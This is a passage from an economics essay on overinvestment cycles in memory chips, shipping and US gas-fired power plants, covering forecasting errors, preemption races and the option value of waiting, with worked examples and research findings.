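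Governments also helped weak companies stay in the market. The German state of Saxony planned to lend $205 million to Qimonda, the country's main memory maker, but Qimonda declared bankruptcy on 23 January 2009. IEEE Spectrum reported that Taiwan intended to offer its makers about $6 billion. Taiwan also tried to merge them into one company, but their owners could not agree. In Japan, Elpida received 30 billion yen from a state bank and larger loans from private ones. These kept it going until February 2012, when it filed for bankruptcy protection with $5.6 billion of debt. Such rescues prolong losses for every company in the market because they keep open capacity that would have closed.

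By March 2009 it was fairly clear who would give way.

| Company | Share of its capacity in use, March 2009 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 100% | bought Elpida in 2013 |
| Samsung | 89% | was still the largest maker in 2015 |
| Elpida | 87% | filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012 |
| Hynix | 71% | survived, as SK Hynix |
| Nanya | 40% | shrank to a minor role |
| Powerchip | 23% | shrank to a minor role |
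| Promos | 15% | shrank to a minor role |

The figures for capacity in use come from Lee. They are a limited guide to a company's finances, since Elpida could not pay its debts even though its plants were busy. The industry had shrunk to three main makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron, which according to McKinsey's *Memory* hold more than 90% of the DRAM market. Hitachi, IBM, NEC and Texas Instruments had also made memory chips but left the business.

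### Three makers and another glut

A large maker has reason to limit its expansion, because new supply lowers the price of everything it already sells. Suppose the industry sells 100 units at a price of 1, and each 1% of extra supply lowers the price by 2%. A company that sells 38 units and adds one more will sell 39 at 0.98, so its revenue rises by only 0.22. A company that sells 2 units and adds one more raises its revenue by 0.94. An industry of three large makers should therefore build less than an industry of fifteen small ones.

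Early evidence of such restraint came in 2009, when the makers cut both production and capacity for the first time in five years. Hutcheson reports that the price per bit rose 77% between January and December, and that makers returned to profit although their sales fell. He thinks they had begun to put profit ahead of market share. The recovery did not last, and from 2010 to 2012 the industry again had too much capacity. After Elpida's failure, prices stabilized and the three survivors made large profits while holding back expansion.

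Lee concluded in 2015 that the cycle would fade, provided that entry remained very difficult and no new technology from outside upset the industry. In *Memory Gluts*, written during a later price collapse, Hutcheson compared predictions of an end to gluts with denial.

The slump of 2022–23 is a good test of Lee's forecast because the three makers had dominated the market for about a decade, and the result counts against it. Unsold stock reached 31 weeks' worth in the first quarter of 2023, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, a newsletter from a chip research firm. Three companies can still misjudge demand when they have to guess it two years ahead. But stocks were back to normal by 2024, and the same three companies still lead the market. Concentration seems to have made gluts shorter and less likely to drive companies out of the market, but it hasn't prevented them.

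### The shortage of 2026

The slump gave way to a shortage, mainly because of AI. The processors in AI data centres use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Every production line used for HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. By December 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of available memory capacity, according to an estimate by the market research firm IDC, reported by Android Authority.

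Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times its 2025 average, according to the company accounts cited in 박's *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (2026). Its memory lines ran for all of their available hours. In the third quarter its chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). That is a margin of 72%, whereas margins of 31% at Samsung and 43% at Powerchip were enough to set off the race in the 2006 boom.

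The makers are expanding, but they don't expect to catch up soon. In July Samsung told investors that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung: memory shortage to worsen in 2027*, 2026). In October it forecast that AI demand would far exceed supply in 2027. It expected to raise its capital spending by 60%, from 52.7 trillion won in 2025 to 84.4 trillion in 2026 (金融界, *三星电子第三财季营业利润同比增783%，计划扩大HBM等存储产品销售规模*, 2026). Over the first nine months of the year, about 93% of its investment went into chips.

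SK Hynix, which supplies most of the HBM for the AI chip designer Nvidia, also expects shortages to last for years. It plans new plants in South Korea and the United States, but they are unlikely to ease the shortages before late 2027, according to *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Micron, like the other two, acknowledges that its strategy favours HBM for AI over other memory.

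Companies that sell scarce chips benefit from forecasting shortages, because worried buyers will sign longer contracts at higher prices. Current prices and full factories confirm a shortage now, but they are much weaker evidence of one in 2028.

Memory is one of several bottlenecks. AI processors also need the most advanced logic chips and specialized packaging that joins them to their memory, and TSMC of Taiwan is the main supplier of both. Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor, reports that suppliers across the AI supply chain say they could sell 20–50% more if they had the capacity. Distributors benefit from shortages, so this is a rough guide at best.

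### Why suppliers build more slowly than customers want

Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, attributes the delay to rising AI demand and to manufacturing that has become harder to expand quickly. IDC (2026) also blames "deliberate supply discipline among major producers", who prefer profitability to volume. It is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes, because Samsung's figures would be plausible whether it was holding back or building as fast as it could. Its memory revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for the whole of 2025, while its capital spending is rising by 60%.

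Customers and suppliers also face different risks. An AI company that can't get memory may have to delay a data centre while its competitors open theirs. But if demand falls short, the memory maker is left with an empty fab. The customer therefore wants more capacity than the supplier would choose to build at its own risk. This gap would exist even if suppliers had forgotten 2008, but past gluts make them take the risk of an empty fab more seriously.

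Multi-year contracts can narrow the gap by moving some of the risk to the customer. Chen reports that Samsung is shifting 60–70% of its capacity into binding supply agreements. A company that has already sold most of a fab's output can build it with more confidence, provided its customers can still pay when the chips arrive.

Restraint may already be ending. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028 and says the makers have brought their plans forward by more than six months. Part of the increase comes from China, where CXMT is expanding. CXMT entered the industry after Lee had described the barriers to entry as too high for most newcomers. A smaller maker loses less from a fall in price than Samsung does, so it has less reason to hold back, as in the example with 2 and 38 units.

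Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that a rally in memory shares stalled in July over fears that the market would return to oversupply. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, expects the real test to come when the new factories open, since spending on them adds nothing to supply until then. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– The HBM race*, most HBM is not a commodity, so its price should swing less than that of ordinary DRAM. That protection would be weaker if AI companies all cut their orders at the same time.

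Suppliers' order books may also overstate demand. Counterpoint Research warns of double ordering by server buyers, who order more than they need when they fear a shortage, often from several suppliers, and cancel the surplus later. Memory makers misread demand in 2006, when they built for a surge in computer sales that never came. Binding contracts give them better information this time, because a buyer who has to pay for every chip has little reason to order twice.

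## Shipping: ships ordered in the boom, delivered in the slump

The three big memory makers have some reason to hold back on building, because a new factory lowers the price of everything they already sell. Very few shipowners have that reason in the dry bulk trade, which carries loose cargo such as iron ore, coal and grain. Jeon (2017), in *Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping*, reports that the largest owner of one common type of bulk ship has a 3% share. An owner that small cannot scare rivals out of the market or move prices much, yet the trade still swings between shortage and glut.

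### Why the ships arrive late

The *freight rate*, the price of carrying cargo, jumps when trade picks up, because a steelmaker needs its ore even when the voyage is expensive and the fleet can't grow in a few weeks. Owners then order new ships, which arrive only after the *time to build*, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it. Jeon puts this delay at two to four years for container ships. The *order book* consists of the ships that have been ordered but not yet delivered.

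While the order book grows, the fleet at sea stays about the same size and rates can stay high. An owner who looks only at today's earnings sees as much reason to order in the second year of a boom as in the first.

Owners who don't want to wait can buy second-hand. In a boom, a used ship that can load next week may cost more than a new one that arrives in three years. In a slump, its price falls towards its scrap value. According to Haralambides and Thanopoulou (2014), good opportunities to invest have often come at the bottom of shipping recessions, when used ships were selling for about their scrap price or less. Taking such an opportunity, as Samsung did in memory chips, requires cash, and few owners have much left by then.

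### Ten owners and fifty ships

Suppose 100 ships serve a market. After running costs, each ship earns 70 − 0.4 × fleet size a year, which is 30 with 100 ships. A new ship costs 200 and owners need a return of 10% a year, so a ship must earn 20 a year to break even. For simplicity, ships last forever.

Ten owners each have the money for five more ships. Each expects its own order to bring the fleet to 105 and earnings to 28, well above 20, so it orders. All ten do this, so the fleet grows to 150 and earnings fall to 10. The right number of new ships was 25, because earnings are exactly 20 with a fleet of 125.

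The same mistake raises second-hand prices. If yards take two years to deliver, a buyer who expects a ship to earn 30 a year until then and 28 a year afterwards will pay up to about 283 for a used one, well above the price of a new ship. A buyer who expected the right number of orders would pay about 217. After two years the first buyer has collected 60 and owns a ship worth 100, because it will earn 10 a year.

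Scrapping does little to end this slump. In Jeon's data, a ship's scrap value averages a bit over a fifth of the cost of building one, so a ship here would scrap for about 45. An owner gets more by sailing a ship for 10 a year than by scrapping it, unless the ship is old and needs expensive repairs. For 150 ships to earn 20 each, demand has to grow until the 70 in the formula becomes 80, which takes five years if it rises by 2 a year.

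Misjudging demand could produce the same slump. Suppose the owners count each other's orders correctly and buy 25 ships between them, but the boom is temporary and the 70 falls to 60 before the ships arrive. The 125 ships then earn 10 each. Low earnings alone therefore don't show whether owners misjudged demand or ignored their rivals.

The example contains no strategic race. An owner who knew that the other nine would order 45 ships would expect its own five to bring earnings down to 10, and would not order them without some further gain, such as persuading a rival to cancel. If each owner already had ten ships and foresaw everything, the ten owners would order only about 14 ships in total, because each would take into account the lower earnings on its existing fleet.

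### High earnings, then poor returns

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, compared the current earnings of dry bulk ships with their owners' later returns, which consist of the ships' later earnings plus any change in their price. When current earnings were high, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but later returns were low.

Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model, estimated on the shipping data, in which owners make two errors. Owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. So in a boom they pay too much for ships and order too many, and they earn lower returns than they expected.

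Low returns after a boom do not by themselves prove that buyers made a mistake, because buyers might knowingly accept lower returns when credit is cheap or shipping seems safe. But it would be odd for them to accept lower returns just as many new ships were about to arrive.

Shipowners can easily neglect their rivals. An owner knows its own earnings and orders exactly, but has to work out what many other firms will do. Research firms such as Clarksons track the order book, so an owner can find out how many ships are coming. It may still fail to consider how those ships will affect rates, or to anticipate how many more its competitors are about to order.

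### Do delays cause the overbuilding?

Delays at the yards are one possible explanation for overbuilding, since owners could not order too many ships by accident if each new ship lowered rates immediately. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, examined this with a model of when owners buy new ships and scrap old ones, using records of second-hand sales. The price of a used ship reflects what its buyer and seller expect it to earn, so Kalouptsidi could estimate a ship's value from these sales instead of assuming how owners forecast.

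Kalouptsidi then compared the actual delivery delays, which lengthen when shipyards are busy, with a constant delay and with no delay. Each step towards instant delivery lowered freight prices and significantly raised the level and volatility of investment. An earlier version, *Time to Build and Shipping Prices* (Kalouptsidi, 2011), also reports that freight prices became less volatile and the firms sending cargo were better off.

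On average, delivery delays reduce investment in ships. An owner who has to wait three years for a ship knows the boom may be over before it arrives, and so orders less. If delivery were instant, the ship could earn boom rates at once, and orders would follow every rise in demand. Delays also make freight rates swing more, because the fleet can't adjust quickly.

Two further pieces of evidence suggest that long waits for delivery discourage orders. Gkochari (2015), in *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector*, modelled competing owners of Capesize ships, the largest common bulk carriers, with data from 2000 to 2013. Without delays, owners in the model did not need market conditions to be as good before they ordered. In April 2025 the average wait for a new bulk carrier passed two and a half years, a seven-year high, according to the shipbroker IFCHOR GALBRAITHS in *Average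 lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025). Yards were giving priority to container ships, which earned them higher margins. The broker thought the wait, high prices and uncertainty about future fuels were discouraging investment in bulk carriers.

The shipowners in Kalouptsidi's model act rationally on their beliefs, but Jeon points out that second-hand ship prices already reflect those beliefs. If buyers were too optimistic, Kalouptsidi's estimates include their optimism. The result is therefore compatible with Greenwood and Hanson's finding that owners misjudge booms.

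Delays do the most damage when owners neglect their rivals. Suppose the ten owners in the example order one after another and the yards deliver at once. The first order lowers earnings to 28, the second to 26 and the fifth to 20. The sixth owner sees that five more ships would lower earnings to 18, and does not order. These owners are as short-sighted as before, but they end up with the right 25 ships because each sees the effect of the previous orders. When delivery is delayed, as when a data centre takes years to open, all ten can commit before the first delivery lowers earnings.

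Kalouptsidi notes that government subsidies for shipbuilding, common in China, South Korea and Japan, affect how quickly yards deliver ships.

### What container lines knew

Container lines carry goods in standard steel boxes, which the industry counts in *TEU* (twenty-foot equivalent units). Collard-Wexler (2017), in *Discussion of “Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping”*, compares container lines to airlines and bulk shipping to taxis. Container lines run fixed schedules, so when trade falls they can't easily leave ships idle, and they cut prices to fill them. The top three lines own more than 40% of the capacity in Jeon's data, which gives them more reason than bulk owners to consider each other's plans.

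Container shipping lines ordered at the wrong time. Building a ship cost 42% more on average in 2006–08 than in 2009–14, yet the lines ordered over 60% more capacity per quarter in the earlier period. Many of these ships arrived after the financial crisis. The price of sending a container from Asia to Europe fell by more than half between its 2007 peak and its 2009 low.

Jeon used quarterly data from 2006 to 2014 on 17 shipping lines, covering over 95% of the capacity between Asia and Europe. In Jeon's model, the lines learn how demand behaves by re-estimating each quarter how far it swings and how long a rise tends to last. Most models of this kind assume that firms already know these patterns, even if they can't predict next year's demand. Jeon's lines give recent quarters more weight. In the version that fits best, each quarter counts about 2% less than the one after it, so a ten-year-old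 observation has 45% of the weight of the newest.

By 2006 the shipping lines in the model had seen several good years, and they believed that demand was steadier, and its rises longer-lasting, than the full record to 2014 suggests. They ordered heavily, then revised their beliefs sharply after the crash. The model reproduces both the surge in orders in 2007 and the collapse in 2009.

Jeon then simulated the same lines with full information about how demand behaves. They still competed and still could not foresee the crisis, but they ordered 17% less over the whole period, with fewer orders in 2006 and 2007 and more after 2008. The lines' total gain rose by 85%, while shippers, the firms that send the cargo, lost only 3% of theirs.

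Managers' beliefs are hard to observe, so Jeon compared the model's forecasts with a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters. The shipping lines' uncertainty about demand in the model had a correlation of about 0.85 with the forecasters' uncertainty about economic growth, compared with 0.37 for the best alternative model without learning. The match for expected growth itself was weak, with a correlation of about 0.2 and a margin of error nearly as large.

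The 17% excess overstates how badly the lines forecast with the information they had. Jeon estimated the full-information benchmark from demand data up to 2014, including the crash, and no line could have had those data in 2006.

### How much was racing?

Lines in Jeon's model also have two strategic reasons to order ships. The first is that a new ship takes customers from other lines, and its owner ignores those lines' losses. The second is that yards charge more as their order books fill, so a line that expects a boom wants to order before its rivals do. This second incentive resembles the preemption race in memory chips, except that the benefit of moving first is a lower price for the ship.

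To measure these motives, Jeon put all 17 fleets under a single owner with the same beliefs about demand. Orders fell by 34%. The table gives approximate average orders per quarter, derived from the published figures.

| Who decides | Learning about demand | Full information about demand |
|---|---|---|
| 17 competing lines | 180,000 TEU | 150,000 TEU |
| One owner of all fleets | 120,000 TEU | 110,000 TEU |

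Competition adds about 60,000 TEU a quarter when the lines are learning about demand and 40,000 when they have full information. Imperfect knowledge of demand adds 30,000 when the lines compete and only about 10,000 for a single owner. In a boom the lines all become more optimistic, so each sees more to gain from ordering before the others. The published version, Jeon (2022), *Learning and investment under demand uncertainty in container shipping*, likewise concludes that uncertainty both strengthens the strategic motives and causes bigger changes in beliefs.

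The figures make racing look like the larger cause, but a single owner would also order less to keep freight rates high. With a single owner, shippers between Asia and Europe lose $42 billion over the nine years, while the lines gain $92 billion. Jeon counts the $50 billion difference as a gain for society, but this leaves out shippers on other routes, which carried about one and a half times as much cargo. If those shippers lost in proportion, the gain would disappear.

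Merging only the top two lines gives a more cautious estimate. Orders fall by 7.5%, the lines gain $14 billion and shippers between Asia and Europe lose about $1 billion. The merged lines cut their orders by 40% and the others by 2.5%.

### Bigger ships and the end of Hanjin

Container lines also raced to have the largest ships. Maersk of Denmark launched the *Emma Maersk* in 2006, with room for about 15,000 TEU, and in early 2011 it ordered a class of ships that could each carry 18,000 TEU. Rivals had ships of 19,000 TEU by 2015, and the largest passed 21,000 TEU in 2017.

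Lines wanted larger ships to cut costs. Anhua Chen (2025) estimates that, for container ships, a 10% increase in size cuts operating costs by 3.4%. At that rate, going from 15,000 to 18,000 TEU saves about 6%. But the saving depends on filling the ship. If most costs stay the same when a ship sails partly empty, a new ship that is 94% as full as the old one saves almost nothing. A single line could hope to fill its larger ships by taking cargo from others, but the lines could not all do so when trade was weak.

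Maersk's first 18,000-TEU ships arrived in 2013. That year the chief executive of its container business told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an interview Jeon quotes, that when the company ordered them "ours and everybody else's view on growth was somewhat different". This is evidence that the whole industry misjudged growth, although a manager who had ordered ships to stay ahead of rivals might have said the same. Jeon found that the size of a line's existing ships was a poor predictor of how much it ordered, which suggests that the pursuit of scale did not drive the boom.

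In 2014 Maersk and the Swiss-based line MSC agreed to share ships, which made it easier to fill the large ones. Chen estimates that the best ship size for society is around 20,000 TEU at current demand. Larger ships risk concentrating the market in too few lines, which could cost shippers more than they save from cheaper voyages.

Hanjin Shipping of South Korea, then the world's seventh-largest container line, failed in the slump. It had hired many of its ships on long contracts when rates were high, and it had to keep paying after freight rates fell. Most hire contracts last less than a year, so a line that used these shorter contracts could have returned ships it no longer needed.

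Hanjin's creditors refused it more money in August 2016, and it applied for court protection on 31 August. Ports and tug companies turned its ships away or held them because they feared it could not pay. Dozens of ships waited at sea with about $14 billion of other companies' goods on board. A court in Seoul declared Hanjin bankrupt in February 2017.

When Hanjin failed, few ships left the market because other operators took over much of its fleet. The same can happen with any long-lived asset that a new owner can run cheaply. After freight rates soared during the pandemic, the surviving lines again ordered many ships. The consultancy AlixPartners' *2026 Container Shipping Outlook* describes a new oversupply, with the fleet growing faster than cargo volumes, which are growing by 2–6% a year. Maersk's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier.

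### Forecasting errors, racing and their remedies

In dry bulk shipping, the evidence favours forecasting errors. Owners are too small for their orders to change what rivals do, and poor returns followed high earnings, as we would expect if owners had misread the boom. For container lines, the best evidence comes from the full-information version of Jeon's model, in which the 17 lines had the same reasons to race but did not order heavily in 2006 and 2007. Rivalry made the surge larger, but it does not by itself explain why the lines ordered when they did.

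The case is weaker for one error, neglecting rivals' investment. In Jeon's model, shipping lines correctly anticipate how their competitors will behave on average, and the model still fits the data. Neglect is more plausible in bulk shipping, where each owner faces far more competitors.

Better information can reduce forecasting errors. An owner or a bank that accounts for the order book can avoid a bad purchase without waiting for anyone else to change. An owner that forecasts better than others also profits by selling ships in the boom and buying them in the slump.

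Information does much less to stop a strategic race, because each firm is already doing the best it can given its rivals' plans. To stop it, the firms have to hold back together, or someone has to change what they gain by going first. Jeon notes that US antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing on investment, while Japan has allowed some cooperation of this kind. Such an agreement also makes it easier to raise prices, so it can cost customers more than the race did.

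Some policies address neither cause. In 2013 China began paying owners 1,500 yuan, about $240, for each gross ton of old ship they scrapped. In Jeon's simulation of such a scheme, shipping lines scrapped more ships after 2009 but also ordered slightly more, because the payment made buying a ship less risky. The lines gained a little, but shippers' losses from having fewer ships cancelled out the gain.

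## Gas-fired power stations: waiting or building first

A shipowner who orders ships during a boom commits money before learning how long the boom will last. Economists use the term *option value of waiting* for what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more. American power producers gave up this value on a huge scale around 2000, when they rushed to build gas-fired power stations.

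### A queue for turbines

For decades, most Americans bought electricity from local monopolies at prices that state regulators set. Between 1995 and 2002, 22 states and the District of Columbia began opening their markets to competition, and independent producers could build plants there and sell the power to any willing buyer. *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets* (Hill, 2016) gives the fullest account of what followed.

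The independents had good reasons to build. Utilities had added few plants in the 1990s because they still had idle ones from the 1980s, and demand was now growing faster. A new gas plant took two or three years to build, compared with about seven for a coal plant. The best design was the *combined-cycle* plant, which uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. The early independents also earned more than the consultants had forecast for any of their projects, according to the trade publication IJGlobal.

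Only a few companies made large turbines. In an article reproduced in RICHES's *Footnote to History*, Harry Jaeger and William Owen recall that yearly sales had peaked at 9–10 gigawatts (GW) in the 1980s but now passed 60 GW. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.) The makers rationed factory space, and customers had to sign reservation agreements and pay non-refundable deposits.

By 2001 independent producers planned to add 380 GW to a national base of 750 GW, according to Sansom and Schaal's *Why it happened?* Demand was growing by 2–3% a year, so the plans would have covered about 16 years of growth. In September 2000 Seiple and Leitner had already warned, in *US heading for merchant plant overdevelopment*, that some regions could have a glut within a year, just after investors had put in more than $30 billion.

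Additions peaked at 77 GW in 2002 and then fell to 51, 27 and 20 GW in the next three years, according to Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* (2006). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives a lower peak of 58 GW in *Slower Growth for U.S. Electricity Generation in 2003*, but also lists 2002 as the record year. Hill puts the net increase in gas-fired capacity between 1999 and 2006 at over 250 GW, at a cost of more than $240 billion. In 2000 the EIA expected the country to have 93 GW of combined-cycle plant in 2010, but it had 239 GW.

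### Falling margins and three bankruptcies

A gas plant earns its margin from the *spark spread*, the price of electricity minus the cost of the gas used to generate it. A modern plant uses about 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour. With gas at $3 per million BTU and electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, the spread is $19. If new plants push the price of electricity down to $30, the spread falls to $9, so a 25% drop in price cuts the margin by more than half. If gas then doubles to $6, the fuel costs $42, and the plant loses money by running.

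These figures are illustrative, but producers did face both problems. As the new plants opened, the average plant's rate of use in the restructured states fell to a two-decade low. Gas prices rose sharply in late 2004. Lenders had already become nervous after the Securities and Exchange Commission announced in October 2001 that it was investigating Enron, the energy trader. Within six months of the announcement, producers had dropped almost a quarter of their planned turbine capacity.

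Calpine, one of the largest independents, at first saw the trouble as an opportunity. Oil & Gas Journal's *Slumping prices don't deter electric producers' construction plans* reports that Calpine kept its target of 70 GW by 2005 and spoke of a "first mover" strategy. One of its executives expected other companies to scrap their plans as credit tightened, and Calpine's efficient new plants to make money even with a lower spark spread. DuPont reasoned similarly in 1975, but it had a much larger cost lead and far fewer rivals.

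NRG filed for bankruptcy in May 2003, Mirant in July 2003 and Calpine in December 2005. According to the construction magazine ENR, one of Calpine's problems was that it could hardly use about 2 GW of its generating capacity, because the local utility, Entergy, kept running its own old plants and there were no spare power lines to carry Calpine's output elsewhere.

The plants kept running after the companies that built them got into financial trouble. Shale drilling cut the average price of gas from nearly $9 per million BTU in 2008 to under $3 in 2012, and gas plants began to replace coal. Gas has been the largest source of American electricity since 2016 (EIA, *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024*, 2025). About half of the combined-cycle fleet running in 2022 opened between 2000 and 2006 (EIA, 2022).

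The plants' later usefulness doesn't show that they were built at the right time. A plant that stood half idle for a decade would have been just as useful in 2016 if its owner had built it in 2010 and used the money for something else in the meantime. Hill estimates the loss to society at $11.2 billion between 1998 and 2013, or about 5% of what the plants cost. The estimate ends before most of the years in which the country relied on the plants.

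### What waiting is worth

Avinash Dixit, whose model of entry deterrence started this subject, developed the standard account of waiting with Robert Pindyck. Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns 10 in its first year. After that it will earn either 15 or 5 a year forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it spends 100, earns 10 at once and expects to earn 10 a year afterwards. That later income is worth 100 today, so the expected gain is 10. Under the usual rule of investing whenever the expected gain is above zero, the firm should build.

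If the firm waits a year, it can see which case has arrived before deciding. In the good case, a plant is worth 165 (15 at once and 150 for the years after), so building it gains 65. In the bad case, a plant is worth only 55, so the firm doesn't build. The expected gain from waiting is half of 65, discounted by a year, or about 29.5. That is nearly three times the gain from building now.

Delay by itself adds no value here, since a firm that waited a year and then built in either case would gain only 9.1. The other 20.5 of the option's 29.5 value comes from the freedom not to build in the bad case, which would have lost 45. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) treats the lost option as part of the cost of investing. On that view, building now costs 100 in cash and 29.5 in forgone opportunity, which is more than the plant's value of 110.

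More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the two cases were 18 and 2 a year, the average would be the same and building now would still gain 10, but waiting would be worth 44.5. Waiting would lose this advantage if the firm could sell the plant back for 100, so the argument applies to sunk costs.

This assumes that the opportunity will still be there next year. Suppose there is room for only one plant, and a rival may build it while the firm waits. If the chance of that is 50%, waiting is worth half of 29.5, or 14.8, which is still more than building now. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is about 66%. Above that, the firm should build now, even though it knows it has a 50% chance of regretting it.

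The number of rivals can determine whether a firm's risk of losing the plant by waiting is above or below 66%. Suppose several identical firms would each have an equal chance of getting the plant next year if they all waited. With two firms, each can expect 14.8 from waiting, so both can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. With three, each can expect 9.8, just below the 10 from building at once, so one of them will build today.

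The firm that builds today can also go bankrupt even if building was a sensible decision. If it borrowed 80 of the 100 it spent, it cannot repay the loan in the bad case, when its plant is worth 55. NRG, Mirant and Calpine may therefore have made sensible decisions in 1999, even though they later failed.

### How competition uses up the option

In 2002, the economist Steven Grenadier extended the argument to several firms that repeatedly add capacity while demand changes randomly. As with the memory makers, a firm with a small share of the market has less reason to wait, so it builds sooner.

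In a version of the model where a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.5%, a lone firm waits until new capacity is worth 3 times its cost. Two firms wait until it is worth 1.5 times its cost, five firms 1.15 times and ten firms 1.07 times. With many firms, the gain from one more plant is close to zero, so the simple rule of building as soon as capacity is worth its cost, which a lone firm should ignore, becomes nearly right.

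Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, found a problem with this result. Grenadier's firms each choose a plan and stick to it whatever the others do. If firms can react to each other, one of them can build a little earlier than planned. The extra supply makes it less attractive for the others to expand, so the early firm takes growth they would have had. Every firm can see this, so they keep building earlier until the option to delay is worth nothing, however few firms there are. Firms can avoid that outcome if each can credibly threaten to answer early building with more building of its own, but the power producers evidently did not avoid it.

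Grenadier's model also does not cover who builds first. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) studies two firms that can each build one plant. In its example, a plant costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, and income grows by 1.5% a year on average but swings around that trend. A second plant cuts the first plant's income by a third. A lone firm that ignored the value of waiting would build as soon as a plant earned 3.5 a year. The table shows when firms that account for that value would build. Huisman and colleagues use swings of 10% a year, and the same formulas give the row for 20%.

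| Typical yearly swing in demand | A lone firm builds when its plant would earn | The first of two rivals builds when its plant would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 a year | 4.7 a year |
| 20% | 8.4 a year | 6.2 a year |

The race to build first removes only part of the value of waiting. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the race stops when leading is worth no more than following, and here the follower can still wait.

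The outcome is worse if the market opens when income is already above the level that would have started a race. Suppose a plant would now earn 6 a year. Building alone is worth 39 to a firm, following later 28, and building at the same moment as the rival 14. Neither firm wants to be second, and neither can be sure what the other will do. In the symmetric solution, each builds immediately with about 45% probability, and they build at the same moment about 29% of the time. At slightly lower incomes, building at the same moment loses money.

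Deregulation created something like this situation. States opened their markets when electricity was already expensive, so nobody had been able to build earlier, when a gradual race would have begun. Dozens of producers could then start building at the same time, and each had trouble seeing what the others planned to build.

### When uncertainty restores waiting

Higher uncertainty delays building even in a race. In the table, when the swings in demand double, the first rival waits until its plant would earn 6.2, the same level at which a lone firm would build in the calmer market.

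High uncertainty can also end the race, but only for firms that already have business to lose. Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort's *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999) describes markets in which two firms race when uncertainty is low, but both do better by waiting and investing together later when it is high. Huisman and colleagues give an example with two established firms, each selling an older product that the new investment would partly replace. Both wait until demand is twice the level at which a firm sure of going first would have invested.

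A firm will build first if the prize for doing so is large enough, however uncertain the market is. The agreement to wait is also unspoken, and either firm can break it. A firm with no existing business has no income to protect, and in the version of the model for new markets, the only outcome is a race to build first. Most of the independent power producers had no existing business in the states they entered.

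The result also depends on how much the firms' costs differ. When one firm can build much more cheaply, its rival cannot expect to build first, so the cheaper firm can wait almost as long as it would without a rival. When the gap is small, the weaker firm might build first, so the stronger one has to build sooner. In that range, higher costs can even benefit the weaker firm, because its rival no longer sees it as a threat and builds later.

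Uncertainty also affects plant size. In *Strategic Capacity Investment Under Uncertainty* (2013), the first firm to invest builds more than it otherwise would, to delay the second. If uncertainty is moderate, the race leads it to build so early that it can only justify a small plant, smaller than its rival's. If uncertainty is very high, it waits longer and builds the larger plant. This partly explains why Huberts and colleagues found incumbents building early and small.

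### Racing or following the crowd

Hill asked whether the power producers had raced in this sense, and compared the boom with several models of entry. The comparison between states is the strongest part of the study. It covers 2000–06 and separates the southern states because demand was growing fastest there. None of the southern states opened their markets. The last column is calculated from Hill's figures.

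| States | Electricity sold in 2000 (terawatt-hours) | Combined-cycle capacity added, 2000–06 | Capacity added per terawatt-hour sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened to competition | 1,727 | 129 GW | 75 MW |
| Southern, regulated | 914 | 45 GW | 49 MW |
| Other regulated | 770 | 16 GW | 21 MW |

Cheap credit and better turbines were available in every state, so they cannot explain why states with competitive markets built so much more. After allowing for demand and costs, Hill finds that opening a state's market to competition added nearly 600 MW a year to its combined-cycle capacity at the peak. Independent producers had to guess what their rivals were building, whereas a regulated utility knew about every plant in its area.

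Hill argues that if firms had built to keep others out, the earliest plants should have been the largest and building should have dropped off quickly. The plants of 1998 and 1999 were only slightly larger than those that followed, and smaller than those of 2005 and 2006. Hill prefers the explanation that firms copied each other: a producer that saw more competitors entering than it expected inferred that they knew something it didn't, and entered too. Poor coordination and low interest rates made the effect worse.

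This is good evidence against deterrence by size, which would have had no realistic chance of working with so many entrants. It is weaker evidence against a race to be early, because a producer rushing to secure turbine slots, sites and grid connections before others took them might well build a plant of ordinary size.

Hill also relies on how long the boom lasted, since firms that paid attention to demand should have stopped sooner. But by Hill's own figures, planned investment peaked in 2001 and then fell quickly. Many of the plants that opened later must already have been partly built, and finishing them could be sensible for the same reason that DuPont finished De Lisle. Copying probably mattered while investment was rising, when public warnings of a glut had so little effect, but it is not needed to explain why plants kept opening after the peak.

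### Debt as a reason to hurry

A firm can also lose the value of waiting when it has no rival. The best-documented case is shale drillers, whose gas later made the power stations profitable. An undrilled well is an almost pure option, because the driller can leave the oil or gas in the ground until the price is right.

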